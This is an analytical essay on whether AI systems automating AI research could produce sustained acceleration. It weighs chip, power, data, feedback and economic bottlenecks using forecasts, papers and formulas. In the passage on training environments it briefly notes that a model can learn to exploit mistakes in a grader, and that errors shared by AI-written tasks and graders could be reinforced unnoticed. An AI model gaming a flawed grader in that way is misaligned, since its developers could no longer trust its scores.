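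In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. OpenAI also produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, the area of physics that a further Millennium problem is about. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 quantum conjecture by its third day of work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

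This was probably a discontinuity in the solving of famous problems, though nobody can measure its size well. Before September, people had solved one Millennium problem in 26 years. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results alone represent 52 years of progress in about three months. That would be a moderate discontinuity, but one earlier solution is too few to establish a trend, and Cunningham and Rush had considered the list too sparse to use. The number of hard problems solved within weeks of one another is better evidence than the 52-year figure.

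Results can jump even when ability improves steadily. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Early in 2026 they were solving lesser-known open problems. A list of solved problems doesn't include partial proofs, so progress may not show up there until models can finish a proof. Similarly, gradual improvements in aircraft produced no transatlantic flights until a plane could make the whole crossing. Unsolved problems had also accumulated for decades, and OpenAI tried thousands of them at once. The rate of solutions could therefore fall again once AI has worked through the problems it can solve.

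### Whether AI research will follow

Patel argues that the same thing will soon happen in AI research and now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel cites Ord's objection that there is little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields. But AI systems solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and Patel thinks AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a powerful new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures, while AI companies mainly want a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why.

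Persistent AI agents with wide knowledge might find combinations of ideas that people have missed. The history of the Transformer provides some support for this. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes it could have been invented two years earlier, because researchers had already found important ingredients such as attention, a way for a model to relate distant parts of a text.

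If such combinations exist, finding them could greatly speed up AI progress for a while. But a backlog of missed ideas is finite, so it would more likely produce a jump or a temporary burst than continuing acceleration. For the acceleration to continue, each improvement would have to put enough new ideas within reach to replace those already used. Ideas are also harder to check in AI than in mathematics, because testing some training methods requires an expensive large-scale run.

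The flat records for algorithms are a more direct challenge to Patel. The nanoGPT contest has a clear goal, a reliable score and experiments that need little compute, so AI should have transformed it early if success in mathematics carried over easily. Cunningham and Rush quote Jerry Tworek as saying that people have already used many tokens on the contest with "not much coming out of it yet". However, they wrote their note in August, when their evidence for an acceleration in mathematics was also weak. The models that produced the autumn results may do better at algorithms too.

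Cunningham and Rush designed their dataset so that they can keep updating it. If the nanoGPT record and similar contests improve much faster in 2027, that would be good evidence that the gains in mathematics are carrying over to at least the easily scored part of AI research. If they don't, secrecy could still explain it, but it would be harder to believe that a general breakthrough in research ability had left every public contest on its old trend.

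## Chips and electricity

AI systems that do research can work only as fast as their chips allow. A company can, within days, move chips between training models, running these AI researchers and testing their ideas, but getting many more chips takes years.

### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if all its capacity for running models went to research. The estimate is based partly on how much text agents generated in METR's 2024 test, and newer agents tend to reason for longer. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), notes that reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text generation. This makes the lower end of the range more plausible for now. But the price of running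 a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, so the number of researcher equivalents could rise quickly.

Paying customers need the same chips. If OpenAI ran AI researchers on only a tenth of its capacity, the central estimate would fall to 2 million AI researchers, which is still hundreds of times the number of human researchers any AI company employs.

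Those researchers would soon have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Suppose the 2 million share another million chips for testing ideas. Each would get 12 chip-hours a day, enough for one attempt at the ten-hour post-training task in *PostTrainBench*. But an experiment that needs 1,000 chips for a week takes 168,000 chip-hours. Even if the company used the chips for nothing else, it could complete only about 143 of these experiments a day, and if the researchers took turns, each would get one every 38 years. They could avoid much of the wait by pooling results and choosing experiments carefully, but most would never test an idea of their own at that scale.

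A company would therefore run fewer AI researchers than its chips allow. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, progress is fastest when 55% of the research chips run AI researchers and 45% run experiments. Ho and Whitfill guess that experiments matter more, with compute accounting for two-thirds of research effort. If so, only a third of the chips should run AI researchers.

Better algorithms don't necessarily shorten the queue for chips. If a discovery halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, a company will probably use the saving to train a better model on the same chips. Experiments near that model's size then need as many chips as before. The queue gets shorter only if small experiments become a better guide to large models, or if researchers can partly replace experiments with thought, and the historical data don't settle whether they can.

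### From the chip factory to the grid

The table follows the supply chain from the factory that makes the chips to the grid that powers them. All the figures come from the IEA.

| Stage | Wait or shortage as of spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | About 2 years to bring a new factory into operation |
| Packaging, which encloses the finished chip and connects it to power and cooling | A limit on supply in 2025 |
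| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Shortage until at least late 2027 |
| AI-focused data centres | Capacity more than tripled in 18 months |
| Power equipment | 2 to 3 years for transformers, about 5 for gas turbines |
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

Memory is probably the scarcest component at present. The leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. High-bandwidth memory also takes three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year through 2027.

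The chip supply chain is also vulnerable to shocks. Chip factories need helium for cooling and have no good substitute for it. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the conflict in the Middle East damaged its facilities in early 2026, and chipmakers had to draw on inventories and other suppliers.

Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids the real bottleneck, ahead of chips. This is more convincing for the years after 2027, because a memory factory started in 2026 could open in 2028, while a data centre that applied for a grid connection at the same time might wait until the 2030s. Through 2027, a company that has chips but lacks power at one site can look for power elsewhere, whereas a memory shortage affects every site.

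Some developers in the United States plan to avoid the grid queue by generating their own power from natural gas. The IEA calculates that they have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses, because demand at an AI data centre swings sharply and some generators may fail. Developers also have to wait for gas turbines. Orders for turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. About a fifth of these gas-powered projects had started clearing land or building by spring 2026.

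This building needs electricians, construction crews and people who can install high-voltage equipment. An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually takes four or five years, about as long as the wait for a gas turbine. Higher pay can attract electricians from other building work straight away, but it can't produce many new ones quickly. The IEA's chart of bottlenecks gives timelines for equipment and grid connections but none for labour, so it's hard to say how much a shortage of workers adds to the delays.

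### How fast the electricity supply is growing

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. In April 2026, the IEA projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its latest estimate for 2030 is about 1,000 TWh (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*), which would require growth of about 16% a year.

The IEA says growth is limited by slow grid connections and shortages of transformers, turbines, chip packaging and memory. Local opposition has also limited growth. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 projects in the United States worth an estimated $98 billion.

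Plans far exceed the projection. Morales reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of about 50 GW. Running at full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Many of these sites may open late or not at all.

The IEA's projection rose by only about 5% between April and November, while estimates of AI's effect on research rose a great deal. This suggests that faster AI research has not yet done much to increase the supply of power. But the IEA's model relies on the technology industry's own forecasts of server shipments, so it would not reflect a future speed-up in manufacturing unless the industry already expected one.

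Computing is growing faster than electricity use because chips are becoming more efficient. The IEA projected in April that AI-focused data centres will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If the computing done per unit of electricity also improves 1.35-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for computing per dollar, total AI compute will grow about 13-fold over those five years, doubling every 16 months. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and it could keep growing that fast only by taking an increasing share of the total.

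Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that lead times could also slow the growth of training runs because investors prefer to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before paying for the next stage. If a tenfold stage takes one year from planning to a finished model, compute can grow tenfold a year. If it takes two years, growth falls to about 3.2-fold a year, even if every stage succeeds.

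### How long a training run should last

Training runs for leading models got about 1.4 times longer each year between 2020 and 2025, according to Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI. They argued in 2025 that the increase would end by about May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029, because runs longer than about nine months would stop making sense.

The reason is a trade-off that *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* sets out in a simple form. Suppose a company has to finish a model by a fixed date, T. If it waits until time s to start, it gets better chips but has less time to use them. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate g, the run achieves

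useful training = e^(g × s) × (T − s)

This is largest when T − s, the length of the run, equals 1/g. If only hardware improves, g is about 0.28 a year and the best length is 42.6 months. But waiting also gives the company better algorithms. Emberson and Edelman assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which raises g to 1.4 and cuts the best length to 8.6 months.

Estimates of software progress have since risen. If software doubles every 4.5 months, the same formula gives a best length for a training run of about five and a half months. If software improves tenfold a year, the best length is a little over four and a half months. The limit may therefore have arrived earlier than Emberson and Edelman expected, and it would keep falling if progress accelerated. When software improves much faster than hardware, the best length is about 1.4 times the software doubling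 time, which would be about six weeks if software doubled every month.

Training time therefore slows the loop less than a fixed three-month minimum would. A company whose algorithms were improving that fast would choose shorter runs and accept less computing per run. Chan and colleagues mention that it could also keep improving one model after its main training, but they note that nobody knows how far this can go. The formula also leaves out the time needed to prepare a run and test the result, which may not shrink at the same rate.

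Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. If they stop getting longer, compute per run would grow roughly threefold a year instead of four- to fivefold, unless companies use more chips to compensate. Developers can make up some of the difference by adding newly delivered chips mid-run or by spreading the run across several data centres.

### A software burst before new hardware arrives

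Software can improve a great deal while a company waits for hardware. If software kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would be 40 times better after a two-year wait for a new chip factory, and about 10,000 times better after a five-year wait for a gas turbine.

The growth equation gives a rough estimate of how much fully automated research could improve software in the same two years on fixed chips. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating example, software improves about 500-fold in 17 months, before the factory opens. If r is 0.72 and the loop gradually slows, software still improves about twelvefold in two years. Applying Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute, which cuts λ to a third of its value in the accelerating example, gives about a tenfold improvement.

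These gains are comparable to the 13-fold growth in AI compute that the IEA's figures imply for 2025 to 2030. So even a loop too weak to sustain itself could, in two years, produce gains equal to about five years of hardware growth, and a chip shortage would not prevent this.

The main weakness of this argument is its assumed starting pace. All three calculations start with a doubling in 4.5 months, a rate that companies achieved while their chip supply was growing quickly. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much past progress depended on that growth. If holding the chip supply constant halved the starting pace, the twelvefold gain would shrink to about fivefold. But adding millions of AI researchers could make the starting pace much faster, at least until waiting to run experiments limited progress.

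Limits on hardware supply are therefore weak evidence against a large burst of progress, but stronger evidence against one that continues for many years. The longer a burst lasts, the more likely researchers are to run out of ideas they can test and use on the chips they already have.

### Whether AI can speed up the supply

Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps design chips and could one day help automate chip production through better robots. Their example for chip design is AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system described in a 2024 article, which arranges the components on a chip. AlphaChip shows that AI can do part of the design work, but not that chips now improve faster than they would without AI.

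Faster design could still have an effect fairly soon, because existing factories can often make new chips. Suppose a new generation takes two years to design and one year to make and install. If AI made the design work instant, generations could arrive three times as often. Any further speedup would require faster manufacturing. A better processor would also help little while memory was scarce.

AI may help sooner with electricity, by getting more out of existing grids. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term. AI can contribute to the technology, for example by monitoring lines and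 transformers so that operators can safely run them closer to their limits. But the rules depend on regulators, and the IEA doesn't estimate how much of the 1,600 GW would need AI.

Much of the evidence on whether AI can speed up manufacturing and construction is still about expectations. Venture capital for AI in industrial innovation almost doubled in 2025, the IEA reports, but investment can rise years before factories produce more. Shorter waits for transformers and memory, without a fall in demand, would be stronger evidence. Robots that could do electrical work would matter even more, but manufacturers would first have to build them in large numbers, in factories that also need chips and power.

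### A limit on pace or on the final level

The present electricity shortage is mostly a shortage of grid connections and equipment at particular places, so it slows the loop much more than it limits how far the loop can eventually go. At the 950 TWh projected in April, data centres would use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. Their use would have to double five more times to reach nearly all of it, even if nobody built another power station.

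The growth equation shows how hardware could set that pace. Suppose r is below 1 and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to both software quality and the number of chips, measured by their computing power. A growing supply of chips then keeps the loop going, and software growth settles at a steady multiple of hardware growth:

software doublings per hardware doubling = r / (1 − r)

Software doubles once each time hardware does if r is 0.5, and about 2.6 times if r is 0.72. With AI compute doubling every 16 months, software would double every 16 months in the first case and about every six in the second. Both are slower than the recent doubling time of 4.5 months. Growth in either case would be fast but ordinary, and can continue as long as companies keep adding chips.

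If r is above 1, the chip supply doesn't become the main limit on progress until physical limits push r below 1. Nobody knows how much software can improve before then. The improvement could be tenfold or millionfold.

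## Training data and feedback from the world

More chips help only if a model has something useful to learn from. For most of their history, language models have learned from text written by people. Under the usual rule for dividing a training budget, the best amount of text grows with roughly the square root of compute, so a company that quadruples its compute wants about twice as much text. If good text ran out, automated research would need another source of training data, or algorithms that learn more from less data.

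### The supply of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) forecasts when developers will use up the public text that people have written. It estimates that the web pages indexed by search engines hold about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough for training, but training on the good text several times can be as useful as having up to about five times as much of it. After both adjustments, the stock came to about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would use the whole stock in about 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

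Training sets have probably grown more slowly since then, at least at companies that disclose the sizes. The trend implied roughly 60 to 90 trillion tokens by mid-2026, but the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 33 trillion. That is a little over twice the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, or growth of about 1.5-fold a year. Starting from 33 trillion, a developer would reach the limit in about 2029 at the old rate and about 2032 at the slower one. DeepSeek may not be typical, though, and companies such as OpenAI and Google have kept the sizes of some leading models' training sets secret.

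Developers have also started to replace human text with text written by AI systems (synthetic text), well before human text runs out. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text. The dataset included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens.

The other ways to get more text look worse. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Using private messages and social media posts would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and seriously violate people's privacy. OpenAI's models were reportedly already writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, but such synthetic text may not teach a model anything new.

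### Models that learn from their own output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested what happens when each model is trained on the previous one's output. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Their output became more typical overall but also included errors that the original model would never have produced. The researchers call this decline model collapse, and it begins with the loss of rare material.

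Rare material can disappear by chance, even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact. A model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 0.1% chance of mentioning the fact. The chance that none of them mention it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, the next model's training data would not contain the fact, so that model could not pass it on. The table shows the approximate chance that a fact has disappeared after several generations.

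| Documents that mention the fact at the start, out of 1,000 | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 4% | 40% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Keeping the original documents prevents this kind of loss, because at least one document will always mention the fact. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing earlier data with adding to it, using small language models trained on children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data. In a simple mathematical model, the first generation adds one unit of error. If new data replace old, each later generation adds another unit, making 20 after 20 generations. If data accumulate, the second generation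 adds 1/4 of a unit, the third 1/9 and so on, and the total stays below 1.65.

The remedy worked less well for images of faces. Errors still rose slowly as data accumulated, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. But it compares training sets of the same size, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, while Gerstgrasser's team kept all the real data and added to it. Researchers also use "collapse" both for a model that is somewhat worse than one trained on real data and for a model whose errors grow without limit. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that accumulating data can prevent unlimited growth in errors even as the real share falls towards zero.

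How much real data developers need is still uncertain. Shumailov's team saw only a minor decline when they kept 10% of the original data, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares are not enough. Total collapse seems unlikely for companies that keep their old datasets, which they have good reason to do. However, a feedback loop requires each model to be better than the last, and avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that.

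### Filters and rewriting

A model's output can improve its successor only if something separates the good output from the bad. In one test in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on ten million unchecked synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had been trained on only one-fiftieth as many. Selecting examples with a perfect checker nearly doubled the new model's accuracy.

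Real checkers are imperfect. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, using another model to filter out bad examples. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real images. But they also prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering pulls the results towards the checker's own estimate. If the checker is consistently biased, the early gains level off and can reverse. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), a narrow filter also removes the variety that later generations need.

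Rewriting human text is a less ambitious use of synthetic data, and it works fairly well. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages alone gave no speed-up, and textbooks a model wrote from scratch did worse. The study covers only one generation of synthetic data and models of up to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

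*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. One of them scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than otherwise identical models trained mainly on Wikipedia or educational PDFs, but it did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge. A leading AI model also supplied the examples used to train the text generators, so some of the small model's ability probably came indirectly from the leading model's much larger training set. This method gets more use out of existing human knowledge but can't do much to add to it.

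### Attempt, check, reinforce

Reinforcement learning can teach a model things that no human text contains, provided something can check its work. For a coding task, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a program with a bug and a set of tests that the program currently fails.
2. The model attempts the task many times, perhaps 64. Some randomness in its output makes the attempts differ.
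3. An automatic grader runs the tests and scores each attempt, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. Training adjusts the model's numbers to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.
5. The improved model moves on to other tasks, including some that it could not solve before.

In a simple version of the method used for *DeepSeek-V4*, the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others:

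credit = attempt's score − average score of all attempts at the task

If 2 of 64 attempts succeed, the average score is about 0.03, so each success gets a credit of 0.97 and each failure gets −0.03. If all the attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 6% chance. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks just beyond what a model can already do reliably, and human text is still useful for getting the model to that point.

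Unlike the models that collapsed, this one gets new information in every round, because the grader shows which attempts worked. It can also find solutions that no person has written down. Chan and colleagues credit this approach with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check an answer quickly and cheaply. In these fields, the shortage of data becomes partly a shortage of compute, because developers can use chips to generate attempts instead of collecting more text.

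### The market for training environments

A training environment is the software in which a model attempts tasks. It could be a code project, a copy of a spreadsheet program or an imitation of a travel website. Each task adds a grader and an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026). Specialised start-ups, AI companies' own teams and firms that used to sell human-labelled data build many of the environments. Software companies also seem to help build environments around their own products. Early demand was for mathematics and coding, but demand for office work is now growing quickly. According to Barber and Denain, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated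 that a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

AI could make these tasks cheaper, but the saving would be limited because developers would still have to pay for the compute to train on them. By one estimate that Barber and Denain cite, that compute costs about $2,400 per task. If AI created the tasks for free, the total cost per task would fall by 8% to 45%, depending on the task's original price. AI would help more by increasing the number of tasks, since the interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to making more. Managers have to recruit experts, keep them motivated and make sure they aren't just having a language model write the tasks.

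It's unclear how much of this work AI agents already do well. Agents in *PostTrainBench* had to find or create their own training data, and the synthetic text in *It's All Training* came from specially trained models. But one researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to build buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Mistakes in a grader are worse, because a model can learn to exploit them. A task often needs many revisions before a high score reliably means the model has solved it. If AI systems wrote both the tasks and the graders, an error they shared would be hard to notice, and each new model could learn it more thoroughly.

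### Fields where the answer comes slowly

Chan and colleagues expect progress in areas such as biology to depend more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. Suppose checking a proposed change to a cell takes two weeks and costs $500. Sixty-four attempts would cost $32,000, and 100 rounds of experiments, each building on the last, would take almost four years. Laboratories could run more experiments at once, but each round would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

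Robotics is partly easier, because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking. But a simulator is another imperfect checker. If it models friction slightly wrong, a robot may learn movements that work only in the simulator, and researchers need time and real machines to find this out.

Long-term strategy is even harder to learn, because a company's ten-year plan produces one result after ten years, and nobody can rerun the decade to see whether another plan would have done better. Simulated businesses could provide quick practice, but the simulator's rules may not match the real world.

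Training a model to choose research questions has a similar problem, since a question's value may become clear only years later. It is easier to train a model to predict which of two ideas will work better, because its predictions can be checked against past experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, *Predicting empirical AI research outcomes with language models* (2025) found that AI systems can sometimes do this more accurately than human experts. This skill would help a company decide which experiments to run first, but it is less useful for judging a new question, because there are few past results to learn from.

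### Whether skill transfers

Training in easily checked fields would matter much more if the skills carried over to other fields. A model that learns from coding to break a problem into parts and test its assumptions might also get better at planning biology experiments.

Mostly indirect evidence suggests that skills learned in one area transfer only partly to others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities. AI companies also pay for copies of office software to use in training, which they would have little reason to do if training on mathematics taught office work equally well. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained a single model to imitate them all. This also suggests limited transfer, though specialists may simply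 be easier to train.

There is some evidence that skills in mathematics and code transfer to science. Claude Opus 5.5 met far more of the scientists' conditions on open research problems than Opus 4.8 did, and most of those problems were in physics, chemistry and materials science. However, Anthropic may have also trained the newer model on scientific tasks, so the improvement doesn't show that skills transferred. Researchers could test this better by giving one of two identical models extra training in only mathematics and coding, then having experts compare both models' plans for biology experiments without knowing which model wrote each plan.

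### AI research as a training environment

AI research depends less on transfer than most fields do, because much of it can already be checked quickly. As Chan and colleagues note, agents can change a training method, observe the result and keep the changes that speed up their own progress. Such tasks can also be used to train the agents. The company Prime Intellect has offered to pay people to build training environments, including one for the nanoGPT speedrun, the public contest to train a small language model quickly.

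The cost of giving agents practice at running experiments rises steeply with the size of the experiment. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour. Sixty-four attempts at a ten-hour experiment on one chip would cost about $1,900, which is close to what developers already spend on compute for a typical task. If each attempt instead needed 1,000 chips for a week, the same 64 would cost about $32 million. Companies can therefore give agents a lot of practice at improving small models, but very little at judging what will work on the largest ones.

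This matters less if small experiments predict large-scale results well. If they are wrong in a consistent way, they act like the biased checker in Yi and colleagues' analysis, and more practice makes agents better at finding changes that help only small models. Training a full-sized model can reveal the problem, but it tests many changes together and may not show which failed. A company that completes one such run every three months gets four of these checks a year, however many small experiments its agents run.

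## Institutions and the wider economy

AI companies could make their models far more capable without making technology in general advance much faster. A singularity in the wider sense would also require medicines, power stations and factories to improve at an ever faster pace, and that depends on clinical trials, construction and people's willingness to use something new. The rest of society also affects how quickly AI companies can use AI to build better AI, because customers and investors pay for the research and governments can restrict it.

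### The bottleneck argument

If AI does nine tenths of a project instantly and the rest stays at human speed, the project runs ten times as fast, not infinitely faster. This is Amdahl's law again:

speed-up = 1 / (share of the work that stays at human speed)

Aghion and colleagues applied this reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that even if superintelligent machines became infinitely productive at some tasks, growth would depend on "what is essential but hard to improve". Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations, whose efficiency is limited by thermodynamics, have improved only modestly over the same period.

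Charles Jones, one of the three economists, has since developed this into a theory of "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential and can only partly replace one another. They then ask what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some of them and nothing else changes:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

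Here s is those tasks' current share of the economy, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula to software, about 2% of US output, and to all work a person could do remotely on a computer, which they estimate at a third.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
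| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, so unlimited thinking would make the economy less than a fifth bigger. The gain is this small partly because the formula keeps the amount of other work fixed. The tenfold speed-up above assumes that everyone who did the automated nine tenths of the work can help with the last tenth. If none of them could, the formula gives a speed-up of only 2.7 times at an elasticity of 0.3. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can change jobs.

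AI may also automate the slow 10% of the work that humans still do. If the human share falls from 10% to 5%, the speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times, and at 1% it is 100 times. Halving the human share every year would double the speed every year. This is fast exponential growth, but the speed would become infinite only if the human share reached zero.

Historical evidence gives the reply some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would have grown at least 87% less after that date. Most of the gain came from machines taking over more of the slow work.

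They also simulate two future scenarios. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If the whole economy improves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

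These dates are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks businesses had automated each year, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

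*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement in its title to weak links. But both sides accept that explosive growth is possible once machines can do nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation spreads quickly enough, and growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once the last weak link is automated. The two sides disagree about how fast automation will spread, and Jones and Tonetti base their assumed speeds on past machines. The bottleneck argument therefore seems strong against an economic singularity within a few years of automated AI research, but much weaker against one over several decades.

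### Looking for a singularity in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) proposes a way to test whether one is coming. He argues that fast progress in computing matters for overall growth only if people and businesses can replace other things with information. If they can, they will spend a growing share of their money on information, the part of the economy that improves fastest, and growth will accelerate. If they can't, computing could become almost free and make little difference to growth, because people would still need goods, such as food, that software can't replace.

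This suggests several tests. The table gives their results from the working-paper version, Nordhaus (2015), which used US data up to about 2014.

| Indicator | Expected near a singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on industries with fast productivity growth | Rising share | Failed |
| Productivity growth | Accelerates | Slowed slightly from an average of 1.3% a year |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rose by nearly half a point a year after 2000 |
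| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell more slowly after 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Fell slightly |
| Information technology and intellectual property as a share of capital | Approaches 100% | Rose from about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 |
| Wages | Accelerate | Grew more slowly after 2000 |

Only two of the seven tests were positive, and both indicated that a singularity was about a century away or more. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year, the threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If the trend since 2000 continued, that would happen in about 2100.

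US output per hour outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was a little lower. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since 1947. It averaged 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and has been faster since, but has only returned to about its long-run rate.

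In the third quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. But a single quarter's growth is weak evidence of a boom. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also reported 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, and no boom followed. The Bureau has evidently revised that figure down since then.

The most suggestive evidence is the fall in workers' share of output to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That is the direction Nordhaus's test predicts, but the remaining share, now 47.3%, would take about 70 more years to reach 80% at the rate he projected. Nordhaus also cautioned that economists don't understand why capital's share has been rising. AI could be contributing, but so could anything else that raises profits. Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year, so the wage test is still not met.

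These data are good evidence that the US economy is not in a singularity now. They also fit Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation better than the faster one, in which growth starts at 4.2% a year. But they can't show whether AI research is speeding up, or whether any speed-up sustains itself, because AI companies are still a small part of the economy. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Even if all of it came from American customers, it would be less than 0.2% of US output.

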